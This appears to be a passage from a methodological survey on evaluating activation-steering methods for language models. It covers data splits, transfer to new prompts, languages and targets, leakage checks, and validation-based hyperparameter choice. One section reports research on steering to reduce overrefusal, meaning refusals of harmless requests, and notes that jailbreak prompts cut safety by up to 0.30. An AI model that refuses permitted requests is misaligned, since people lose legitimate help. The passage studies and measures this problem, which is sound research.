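Splitting a dataset prevents a method from scoring well by memorising answers, but the test items still resemble the training items in nearly every way. Braun built vectors from 250 samples per dataset and tested them on 500 others, with no prompt appearing in both groups. He therefore describes the result as in-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on new items from the same source.

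Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, used such splits for several attributes at once. Their method, MAT-STEER, learns one steering vector per attribute and a gate that sets how much of each vector to add at each token. They split TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, into 40 per cent for training, 10 per cent for development (validation) and 50 per cent for testing. Toxigen, which covers toxic language, and BBQ, which covers social bias, already had separate training and validation sets. For these, they tested on the validation sets and split the training sets 80/20 into training and development data. They trained all methods on the combined training sets and scored each dataset separately.

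On TruthfulQA, MAT-STEER raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.9 to 61.9 per cent, while the best competing method reached 58.6. The training mixture covered truthfulness and the test questions were new, so the split supports a claim about questions like those in TruthfulQA, but it can't establish that the steered model is more truthful in general. The same people wrote the training and test questions, and both sets focus on popular misconceptions, so a method could gain simply by making the model reject whatever sounds like folk wisdom.

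Splitting takes more care when one item has several labels. For open-ended tests, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues used HelpSteer, where each response has five ratings, including helpfulness and coherence. If an experimenter samples and splits the data separately for each rating, the same response can end up in the training set for helpfulness and the test set for coherence. Splitting the data by prompt first prevents this.

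### The same attribute in another dataset

Two other tests of MAT-STEER used datasets that had supplied no training data. On ParaDetox, a collection of toxic and neutral sentences, steering turned 86 per cent of a sample of toxic texts neutral. On HH-RLHF, a set of realistic requests to an assistant, GPT-4o rated MAT-STEER's answers above those of LITO, the strongest competing steering method, 59 per cent of the time. Only the HH-RLHF test compares methods, and it measures general helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training mixture covered only in part.

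FaithEval tests models with questions about a passage that contradicts common knowledge. MAT-STEER scored 56.9 per cent, compared with 51.2 for a fine-tuning baseline. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues present this as resistance to misleading text, but the benchmark's title refers to staying faithful to context even if "the moon is made of marshmallows", which suggests that the correct answer follows the passage. If so, FaithEval rewards something close to the opposite of the truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures. The gain would then be evidence that the method is useful, but not that a truthfulness vector carries over to a new dataset.

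In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé provide a cleaner example. They tried to reduce overrefusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They took examples of such requests from the PHTest dataset and tested on other PHTest requests and on a second dataset, ORBench. The next table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first row gives the unsteered model's rates, and the other rows give the changes from those rates. The first two columns measure compliance with harmless requests, and the last two measure safety on harmful ones.

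| Method | PHTest | ORBench | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference-in-means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| SSV | +0.04 | −0.21 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| PartialOR | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

PartialOR is a variant of difference-in-means that removes from the overrefusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for justified refusals. Testing only on PHTest would have made the five methods look similar. Their scores there are within 0.06 of each other, partly because the unsteered model already complied so often that no method could gain more than 0.16. On ORBench their scores differ by up to 0.78, and SSV made the model refuse more.

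PartialOR's large lead may not hold for other models. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every method but SSV gained between 0.34 and 0.38 on ORBench. The compliance rate also counts any answer without refusal wording as compliant, so PartialOR's 1.00 on Llama doesn't mean all the answers were good.

The last two columns apply the same idea to side effects. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, which had also supplied harmful examples for building the vectors. Most methods reduced safety only slightly on these requests. When the request was preceded by a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals), safety fell by 0.19 to 0.30. A comparison will make steering look safer than it is if it tests the intended effect on data unlike the training data but tests side effects only on data similar to it.

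### Another prompt or setting

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was among the first papers to test systematically whether difference-in-means vectors work on prompts other than those that produced them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's persona, and split each 40/10/50 into training, validation and test sets. They then added an instruction to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message or before the user's question.

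Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line. For each strength from −1.5 to 1.5 they computed the logit (the model's raw score before it becomes a probability) of the desired answer minus that of the other answer, and fitted a straight line through the averages. If s(v, D) is the slope for vector v on data D, then the relative steerability of a vector from setting A in setting B is

s(v_A, D_B) / s(v_B, D_B)

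The denominator uses a vector built in setting B itself. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by building the vector elsewhere.

Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets with altered prompts as with ordinary ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. But a rank correlation can't reveal a uniform loss, since it would still be 1 if every dataset lost half of its effect. The average effect did fall, particularly for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer worse between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently, although this correlation was weak (−0.26 and −0.46). Poorer transfer is a problem because people mostly steer towards behaviour that a model does not already show.

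Even with unaltered prompts, steering pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way on several datasets, though the averages did not show this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later found that steering with each of seven prompt types had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. *Steering off Course* tested three methods whose original studies had used only a handful of models. It covered up to 36 models from 14 families and found that effectiveness varied substantially across them.

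Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found more encouraging evidence of transfer in their study of planted hints. They built steering vectors to make models mention the hints in their reasoning, one from each of three datasets, and tested every vector on all three. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, vectors tested on the dataset they came from raised the rate of mentions by 0.26 on MMLU, 0.10 on BBH and 0.06 on GPQA. Vectors from the other datasets did about as well, so the size of the effect depended mainly on the test dataset. On the two smaller models, steering had little effect in most settings, so there was little to transfer.

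These numbers show why the denominator of a transfer measure matters. Suppose a vector from GPQA does as well on MMLU as MMLU's own vector. Its relative steerability is 0.26/0.26 = 1. Dividing its gain on MMLU by its gain on GPQA instead gives 0.26/0.06, or about 4.3. For an MMLU vector that does as well on GPQA as GPQA's own vector, the corresponding ratio is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. These two ratios differ from 1 only because MMLU is easier to steer on than GPQA, so they don't measure how well the vectors transfer.

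### Another language

Yang and colleagues' benchmark suite, SteerScope, uses a ratio of that kind. They built every intervention from English data and tested it on 50 targets, with 20 instructions per target in English and the same instructions in four other languages, including Korean. As before, ΔO is the gain in their combined score over the unsteered model, here measured separately in each language. Then

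retention = ΔO(average of the four other languages) / ΔO(English)

Subtracting the unsteered score in each language corrects for the model's general weakness in a language such as Korean, but not for differences between languages in how easily the model can be steered. Yang and colleagues report no ratio when the English gain is below 0.1.

| Method | English gain, 2B model | Gain in other languages, 2B model | Retention, 2B model | Retention, 9B model |
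|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1.003 | 0.951 |
| A-PSR | 0.947 | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.961 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.219 | 0.101 | 0.462 | 0.879 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.262 | 0.426 | 0.698 |

Prompt Steering (the prompting baseline) and A-PSR kept nearly all of their effect in languages other than English on both Gemma 2 models. Difference-in-means and FLAS lost more than half of theirs on the smaller model, but for different reasons. Difference-in-means raised the concept grade by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. With FLAS, the gain in the concept grade fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Weaker steering might improve some of the difference-in-means answers, but it would be unlikely to restore the missing concept in the FLAS answers.

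Like sample efficiency, retention does not measure the size of the effect. FLAS had slightly lower retention than difference-in-means on the small model but gained more than twice as much in the other languages. On the larger model, the linear probe had the highest retention, 1.23, but gained only 0.26 in the other languages, while Prompt Steering gained 0.98. Someone choosing a method for Korean users should look at the gain in Korean, and a comparison should report both gains alongside the retention ratio.

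### A target absent from training

Most steering methods need examples of a behaviour to attempt it, but HyperSteer needs only a description. Sun and colleagues tested it on 500 targets from its training data (held-in) and 500 that were not in that data (held-out). Both tests used new user instructions, ten per target from AlpacaEval, whereas the training instructions came from the datasets Dolly-15K and GSM8K. The two tests therefore differ only in whether the targets appeared in training.

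| Method | 2B model, held-in | 2B model, held-out | 9B model, held-in | 9B model, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, best version | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

The best version of HyperSteer takes as input both the description of the target and the steered model's activations on the user's instruction. On the larger model, its score was 0.157 lower on unseen targets than on seen ones. Some of this drop could come from the unseen targets happening to be harder. Prompting provides a check because it was trained on neither set. Its score rose by 0.016, so the unseen targets were not harder for prompting. Subtracting prompting's change from HyperSteer's gives an estimated drop of about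 0.17 due to the targets being new, and the estimate for the smaller model is about the same.

HyperSteer slightly beat prompting on targets seen in training but was clearly behind on unseen ones. With only the held-in test, the two methods would have looked about equal. HyperSteer's held-out score rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of training targets.

### How overlap enters unnoticed

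Training and test data often share a question template even when they share no items. Tan and colleagues asked every question with two lettered options and randomised which letter stood for the desired answer, so the vector could not simply point towards "A". Even with this balancing, the model was easier to steer on one corrigibility dataset when the desired answer was B, and on a dataset about self-awareness when it was A. Because the test questions used the same template, part of a good score may depend on it, and measuring how much requires a test in another format.

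Training and test sets may also share patterns if the same language model writes the answers for both. For example, if its truthful answers are longer or more cautious than its untruthful ones, a vector for caution would score well on truthfulness. The judge can introduce a similar link. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that HyperSteer trained on and also graded its output. Sun and colleagues tried training on responses from Gemma 2 instead and got lower scores. They suspected that either Gemma's responses were worse or the judge gave higher scores to text from its own model. Such a bias would favour methods that imitate whole responses, such as LoReFT and HyperSteer, over methods that only average activations.

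Lists of targets can overlap too. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes two lists, Concept500 and Concept16K, as random samples from the same inventory of SAE feature labels. Two independent samples of n₁ and n₂ labels from an inventory of M labels share n₁n₂/M labels on average. For example, if the inventory had 100,000 labels, samples of 500 and 16,000 would share 80 on average, or 16 per cent of the smaller list.

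A held-out set excludes exact repeats of training labels, but it can still contain labels closely related to them. A smaller test set used ten of HyperSteer's held-out targets, including legal terminology, Java interfaces and proper nouns. A training list of 16,000 labels very probably contains others about law, programming and names. HyperSteer's held-out score is good evidence that it can handle new labels from the same inventory, but weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of behaviour.

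### Checks for leakage

Exact duplicates are the easiest to find. Researchers can convert every text to lower case, strip punctuation and extra spaces, and look for training items that also occur in the test set. It is best to compare questions both with and without their answers, since a benchmark may reuse a question with different answer options.

Near-duplicates need a measure of similarity. A common one is the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. It has a weakness that matters here. Take the question "What happens if you swallow gum?" and compare it with two others:

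| Second question | Shared words | Words in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if you swallow mercury? | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Is swallowed gum dangerous? | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

The question about mercury gets the higher score because it has the same template, although only the question about gum gives away the answer. Removing the template before comparing helps prevent false matches like the mercury question. To find leaks like the gum question, one can compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and have a person or a language model read the closest pairs. Any threshold is arbitrary, so an experimenter should read pairs on both sides of it before trusting it.

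Neither check will catch a shared source, so someone has to record where each dataset came from. The instructions in the AxBench training data come partly from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Goyal and Daumé used GSM8K to check whether steering damages general ability. That is a sensible test for vectors built from refusal data, but it would be compromised for vectors built from AxBench. Translations can also hide a shared source. The foreign-language instructions in SteerScope are translated from English ones in AlpacaEval, and comparing words would not match a Korean sentence to its English original. This overlap is useful for SteerScope because only the language changes, but it would be a problem for a method trained on the English versions.

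To check whether the training and test sets share a style, one can train a classifier on superficial features alone, such as an answer's length and first word, and apply it to the test set. If it separates the desired answers from the undesired ones, a steering method could be picking up the same features. The remedy is a test set written by humans or by a different model, with answers of matched length.

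Overlap does not help every method equally, so it can change a ranking. Let p be the share of test items that overlap with training, and let δ be the average improvement that a method gets on those items from having seen them. The method's score is then too high by pδ, and the gap between methods A and B is wrong by

p(δ_A − δ_B)

If 5 per cent of the test items also appeared in the training data, and this raised scores on those items by 40 points for LoRA and 2 for difference-in-means, LoRA's lead would be 1.9 points too large. These numbers are invented, but LoRA plausibly benefits more from overlap because it can train on the same answer many times and learn to reproduce it, while each pair contributes only 1/256 of the average in a difference-in-means vector built from 256 pairs.

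When the training data overlaps with the benchmark, the best response is to delete the shared items from the training data and rebuild every method. Deleting them from the test set takes less work, but the scores are then no longer comparable with those in other papers. If rebuilding is impractical, a paper can report scores separately for the overlapping and the clean items. If a method leads only on the overlapping items, its lead probably comes from having trained on them.

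### Networks trained once and methods fitted to each target

On the larger Gemma model, HyperSteer scored higher on unseen targets than ReFT-r1 did on targets it had trained on. But HyperSteer's network trained on about 1.15 million examples, 72 for each of 16,000 targets, while each ReFT-r1 vector trained on only one target's data. The result therefore doesn't show that a network is the better way to learn a steering vector, because the comparison mixes the ability to learn a target from its examples with the ability to produce an intervention for a new target by drawing on other targets.

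Sun and colleagues found signs that these abilities can improve separately. Increasing the network's depth from 2 to 20 blocks raised the score by 0.026 on seen targets and 0.074 on unseen targets. Starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones raised it by 0.132 on seen targets but only 0.041 on unseen targets. These experiments used just ten targets, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

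A few more test conditions would separate the abilities:

| Condition | Who can take part | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seen target, new instructions | Every method | Quality of the intervention when examples exist |
| New target, description only | Networks and prompting | Handling a target without examples |
| New target, the same few examples for everyone | Every method | Learning from examples, with or without experience of other targets |
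| New target from a family left out of training | Networks and prompting | Generalisation beyond close relatives |

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which introduced FLAS, includes the first two conditions and uses new instructions in both, as do HyperSteer's tests. Only the third condition puts networks and fitted methods on equal terms, because ReFT-r1 trains on the examples from scratch and the network trains further on them. Repeating this with 0, 6, 24 and 72 examples would show how many a fitted method needs to catch up with the network, which is what someone with a small dataset wants to know. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test of sample efficiency, but they took their targets from Concept500, so their pretrained HyperSteer network may already have seen those targets or similar ones.

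For the fourth condition, one can group the target descriptions by meaning and remove whole groups from training, such as all those about law. A simple control is to steer towards each new target with the vector that ReFT-r1 learned for the most similar description in the training data. If the network does no better than this, it may have learned little more than to look up the nearest known target.

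Cost depends on the number of targets as well. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation HyperSteer needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten targets, and fitted a curve to the cost per target when the network trains on c targets:

cost(c) = 87.7 + 1521·e^(−0.0034c)

in trillions of arithmetic operations. A single ReFT-r1 vector took about 666. Setting the two equal gives c ≈ 284, so training the network is the cheaper option only for someone who needs roughly 300 targets or more. For a single behaviour such as truthfulness, the network is economical only if somebody else has already trained it, and a comparison should then state which targets that training included.

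## Choosing settings on validation data

Even with shared training data and a clean test, researchers must choose a method's settings before they can score it. Poor settings can make a good method look weak, and choosing settings on the test items can make almost any method look better than it is.

### The settings of a steering method

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) lists the layer, the strength and the site as hyperparameters of a method that adds a vector. The site is the place within the layer where the vector is added. Other methods have additional hyperparameters.

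| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Methods that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | How far through the model the intervention happens | All activation methods |
| Site | Whether it changes the residual stream or the output of one component | All activation methods |
| Token positions | Which tokens supply the activations, and which tokens the intervention changes | All activation methods |
| Steering strength α | How hard the intervention pushes | Methods that add a vector |
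| Learning rate, batch size, passes through the data | How training proceeds | Linear probes, SSV, ReFT-r1, LoReFT, LoRA |
| Rank | How many directions the learned edit can use | LoReFT, LoRA |
| Step size and number of integration steps | How far each step goes and how often the method recomputes its direction | ODESteer, FLAS |
| Number of attention heads | How many components the method shifts | ITI |
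| Choice of feature | Which dictionary direction to add | SAEs |
| Wording of the instruction | What the model reads before the request | Prompting |

Decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature, also affect the score, but they are part of the test and should be the same for every method. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not penalize repeated tokens, although steering papers often do. This penalty can hide the repetition that too large an α causes and make a higher strength look acceptable.

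Few papers search over everything in the table. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, fixes one layer per model and uses validation data to choose only the strength, separately for each concept and method. This saves a lot of computation, but the comparison is fair only if the fixed layer suits all the methods about equally well.

### The procedure

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test parts before looking at any scores.
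2. For every candidate setting, build the method on the training data. If only α changes, reuse the same vector.
3. Score every candidate on the validation data.
4. Freeze the candidate with the best score.
5. Score it on the test data, once.

In the earlier notation, with V for the validation data, the experimenter finds the θ that maximises S(m, D, θ, V) and reports S(m, D, θ, T) only for that θ.

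Cui and Chen followed these steps for difference-in-means vectors built from a model's own right and wrong answers. They divided each dataset 3:1:1, searched for the layer and strength on the validation part and measured accuracy on the test part. They repeated this process 15 times with different random seeds, so the spread of the results includes the variation from choosing different settings on different splits.

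Step 5 is the easiest to break. A researcher who dislikes the test score, changes the layer and tests again is using the test set as a second validation set.

Cross-validation helps when data are scarce. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) had only 20 responses per strength for each target. They divided the responses into four parts, chose the strength using three and scored it on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They averaged the results over ten random divisions. Every response therefore contributed to the final score without influencing the choice of the strength it was used to test.

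### Why the best validation score is too high

Suppose an experimenter tries K settings that are in truth equally good, with a true average score of μ. Scoring setting k on n responses gives

sₖ = μ + (σ/√n)·zₖ

where σ is the standard deviation of a single response's score and zₖ is a random error from the standard normal distribution, independent for each setting. The expected value of the best score is

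E[max sₖ] = μ + (σ/√n)·E[max(z₁, …, z_K)]

The last term is the selection optimism. The expected maximum of K standard normals is 0 for one setting, 1.16 for five and 1.70 for 14. With σ = 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2 and ten responses, σ/√n is 0.19, which gives the third column of this table:

| Settings tried | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
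| 14 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A method with a true score of 0.5 at all 14 strengths would appear to score 0.82 if the experimenter reported only the highest measured score.

The assumed value of σ is realistic. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports scores for 500 concepts with about ten responses each, and the concept averages have a standard deviation of 0.221. Noise in individual responses contributes σ/√10 to that figure, so σ was at most 0.221 × √10, or about 0.7.

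In practice the optimism is usually smaller than in the table. One reason is that the errors are correlated. An easy instruction raises the score of every strength, and an error that all settings share can't change which of them wins. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the optimism becomes

√(1 − ρ)·(σ/√n)·E[max(z₁, …, z_K)]

The 0.32 falls to 0.23 when ρ = 0.5 and to 0.16 when ρ = 0.75. The other reason is that settings are rarely equally good. A list of 14 strengths usually includes some that have no effect and some that ruin the text, so only the few best have a real chance of being chosen.

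Averaging over many concepts does not remove the upward bias that comes from choosing each concept's steering strength on its own test items. Each concept's score is too high by 0.32 on average, and so is the mean of 500 such scores. Using more concepts reduces only the random error, so the paper reports a narrow confidence interval around a value that is too high.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) picks the best strength separately for each of ten concepts and then averages the scores. Its own method, HARP, scores 0.20 this way. If the same responses were used both to pick the strength and to compute the score, some of that 0.20 is selection optimism. The SAE feature in the same test scored above zero on only one concept at any strength, so its scores had almost no noise to inflate them. Selection optimism grows with the noise in the scores, σ, so it can favour one method over another even when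 both try the same number of settings.

Choosing one strength for all concepts nearly eliminates the problem. With 500 concepts and ten responses each, n is 5,000 and the optimism for 14 equally good strengths is about 0.014. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on their evaluation prompts, which for the same reason probably inflated their scores only slightly.

### How AxBench chose its settings

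Wu and colleagues used separate responses to choose the steering strength and to compute the score. They ran four tasks, one for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Each task had 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept. For each concept, they drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval and generated a response of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 strengths. The score was the harmonic mean of GPT-4o-mini's grades for concept, relevance and fluency.

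Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose the strength, separately for each concept and method, and the other five to score it. The full search takes 140 answers per concept, or 280,000 per method over the four tasks. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, so the researchers scored one answer to each test instruction.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
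|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
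| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Each single-task score is based on 2,500 test answers, except for full fine-tuning, which has fewer because Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error from 2,500 answers is about 0.012. Prompting's lead on the larger model is much larger than that, but on the smaller model prompting and LoReFT score about the same.

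Wu and colleagues fixed the layer rather than searching over it, and the averages hide its effect. ReFT-r1 scored 0.12 lower at the later layer than at the earlier one on the small model, and 0.23 lower on the large model. At the earlier layer, it matched LoRA on the small model and scored slightly higher on the large one, although its overall average is 0.07 lower than LoRA's. Anyone using ReFT-r1 would choose the earlier layer. LoRA's scores hardly differ between the layer columns, because its settings list the same four layers for both tasks on a given model. The comparison between LoRA and ReFT-r1 therefore depends partly on whether one averages over layers or picks the better one.

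Wu and colleagues tuned the training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, separately for each method on ten concepts. These concepts overlap with the 500 in the benchmark, but the overlap can't have mattered much. Even if tuning had raised the scores of all ten by 0.3, the average over 500 concepts would have risen by only 0.006.

The task that the settings are tuned for matters more. For linear probes, SSV and ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that were best at detecting concepts, because they lacked the computing power to tune for steering as well. But good detection does not guarantee good steering. SSV had an average AUROC of 0.91 for detection but a steering score of 0.026. LoReFT and LoRA can't detect concepts, so their tuning cannot have had this disadvantage.

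SSV's strengths may have been unsuitable as well. In AxBench, α is one of the 14 factors times the direction's largest activation, which is the largest value of the dot product h·v. Most of the vectors have length one, but Wu and colleagues left SSV's at its trained length. The largest activation grows in proportion to the length of v, so the size of αv grows with the square of that length. SSV trains its vector for α = 1. The search may never have included a strength that low, and a published sample answer at a factor of 0.2 is already gibberish. The score of 0.026 is therefore weak evidence against learning a steering vector by gradient training.

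### Scaling the strength with evaluation texts

For most methods, the largest activation comes from the concept-detection evaluation texts. The steering test uses different texts (AlpacaEval instructions and the model's own answers), so using the detection texts to set a strength should not leak test data. They supply only one number per concept, and the search over 14 factors largely corrects for that number if it is too high or too low.

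The correction is incomplete because the factors are far apart. Wu and colleagues' list for one SAE variant goes from 10 to 20 to 40. If a single unusual token makes the largest activation 40 per cent too high, every strength on the list is also 40 per cent too high, and the best strength may fall between two of them. The effect was probably small in AxBench, since the SAE score changed by only 0.013 when the maximum came from a different source. Still, taking the maximum from the training texts would take no extra effort and would settle the question.

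### Choosing from five responses

Choosing the steering strength doesn't inflate AxBench's test scores, because no answer is used to choose the strength at which it is scored. But a choice based on five answers often misses the best strength, and the test then measures the method at a worse one.

Each grade is 0, 1 or 2, so the harmonic mean of an answer's grades can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If one answer goes from 0 to 1.5, the average of five answers rises by 0.3. The judge also adds noise. Yang and colleagues cite a small check from AxBench in which five people each graded 30 answers. The people's grades had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's.

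If two steering strengths have true scores that differ by Δ and their errors are independent, the worse one scores higher on the validation data with probability Φ(−Δ/(σ√(2/n))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table gives this probability for σ = 0.6 and the expected loss, which is the probability times Δ.

| True difference Δ | 5 responses | 20 responses | 100 responses |
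|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40%, loss 0.040 | 30%, loss 0.030 | 12%, loss 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 30%, loss 0.060 | 15%, loss 0.029 | 1%, loss 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 15%, loss 0.058 | 2%, loss 0.007 | under 0.1%, loss near 0 |

A loss of 0.06 is almost as large as the 0.074 gap between difference-in-means and SAEs, and the loss could be larger with 14 candidates. Prompting and fine-tuning avoid this loss because they have no strength to choose. AxBench is therefore slightly unfair to methods with an adjustable strength, but not by enough to explain prompting's lead of 0.35 over ReFT-r1.

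Choosing a strength is also harder for weak methods. If the answers that score above zero average 1.2, an overall score of 0.165 means that about one answer in seven scores above zero. At that rate, all five answers at a given strength score zero 48 per cent of the time. Many strengths will then tie at zero, and one lucky answer can decide which strength is chosen.

Choosing the wrong setting does little harm when the best settings perform almost equally well. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), three judges agreed on the best of 39 configurations for only 9 of 20 concepts. But the scores of their top configurations were strongly correlated across concepts (at least 0.93 between judges), so the judges largely agreed on how well each concept could be steered.

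### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, reports in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and several later papers attribute this result to the choice of features. AxBench took its concepts from published feature descriptions, which mostly summarise the texts on which a feature is active. Wu and colleagues themselves attributed part of the poor result to the quality of these descriptions.

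Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. One feature in their paper is active on the word "primary", but a strong push along its direction makes the model repeat "school". Another makes the model write about hair, as its direction suggests. To find features of the useful kind, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes and take the highest-ranked of them in the model's prediction after the neutral words "In my experience,". With r for that token's rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

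P = (1 − r/|V|)·p

A feature's output score is P when the feature is pushed strongly minus P when it is not pushed. Computing the score requires no examples of the concept. AxBench was then rerun on the larger model, with low-scoring features dropped.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
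| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, the score rose by 0.247 before Arad and colleagues removed any features, and filtering added only 0.083. They attribute the overall two- to threefold improvement to feature selection, but suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the first increase. They also changed the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7.

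The averaging method could also explain part of the difference in scores. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each answer's grades and then average across answers. Arad and colleagues first average each grade across a concept's answers and then take the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result. If one answer has grades of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 in AxBench. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the average grades are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither answer both included the concept and addressed the instruction.

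The filter also changes which concepts are tested. Each concept comes with one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 still cover all 500 concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, which Arad and colleagues could have checked by scoring the baselines on those concepts alone. Their result is good evidence that the output score predicts which features steer well, but it doesn't show that SAEs match ReFT-r1 on the same task.

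Jørgensen and Hansen relabeled the SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on posts with the tag and inactive on others, and they kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. They tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the eleven sites, so the results for layer 17 are a fair test of it. The same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

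They also misread AxBench when they criticise it for using one strength for all features. AxBench chose the strength independently for every concept. When they applied their more careful search to 100 random features with the original descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench, which suggests that their improvement came mostly from the features and labels rather than the search. Some of the improvement may come from easier targets, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The LoRA score they compare with was measured on AxBench's concepts, not on theirs.

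Other papers support the view that feature choice matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how they change the model's confidence in its next token, and steering scores rose on all three models it tested. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described features both by what activates them and by what they promote. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features that had reliable descriptions of both kinds. For instance, a feature active on words about cats may promote words such as "cute".

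The choice of feature is a hyperparameter of SAE steering, and AxBench did not tune it for steering. SAE-A came closest, but it selects features by how well they detect a concept. A fairer test would keep all 500 concepts, try several features for each on the validation instructions and score the best one on the test instructions. A concept with no suitable feature would count as a failure, because users of a steering method can't drop the behaviours it handles badly.

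### How large a validation split must be

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a hyperparameter search on 100 samples with a much larger one. Its method, AUSteer, changes up to 100 individual numbers in the model's activations, choosing those that differ most consistently between positive and negative examples. The two hyperparameters are the number of activations changed (k) and the steering strength (α), and the full search varied both from 1 to 100. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. SADI is the strongest competing steering method on all three measures.

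| Measure | Unsteered model | SADI | AUSteer, 100-sample search | AUSteer, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, five tasks | 56.01 | 59.49 | 61.03 | 61.34 |
| Detoxification | – | 86.32 | 88.49 | 89.24 |
| Gain in win rate | – | 13.50 | 22.00 | 22.00 |

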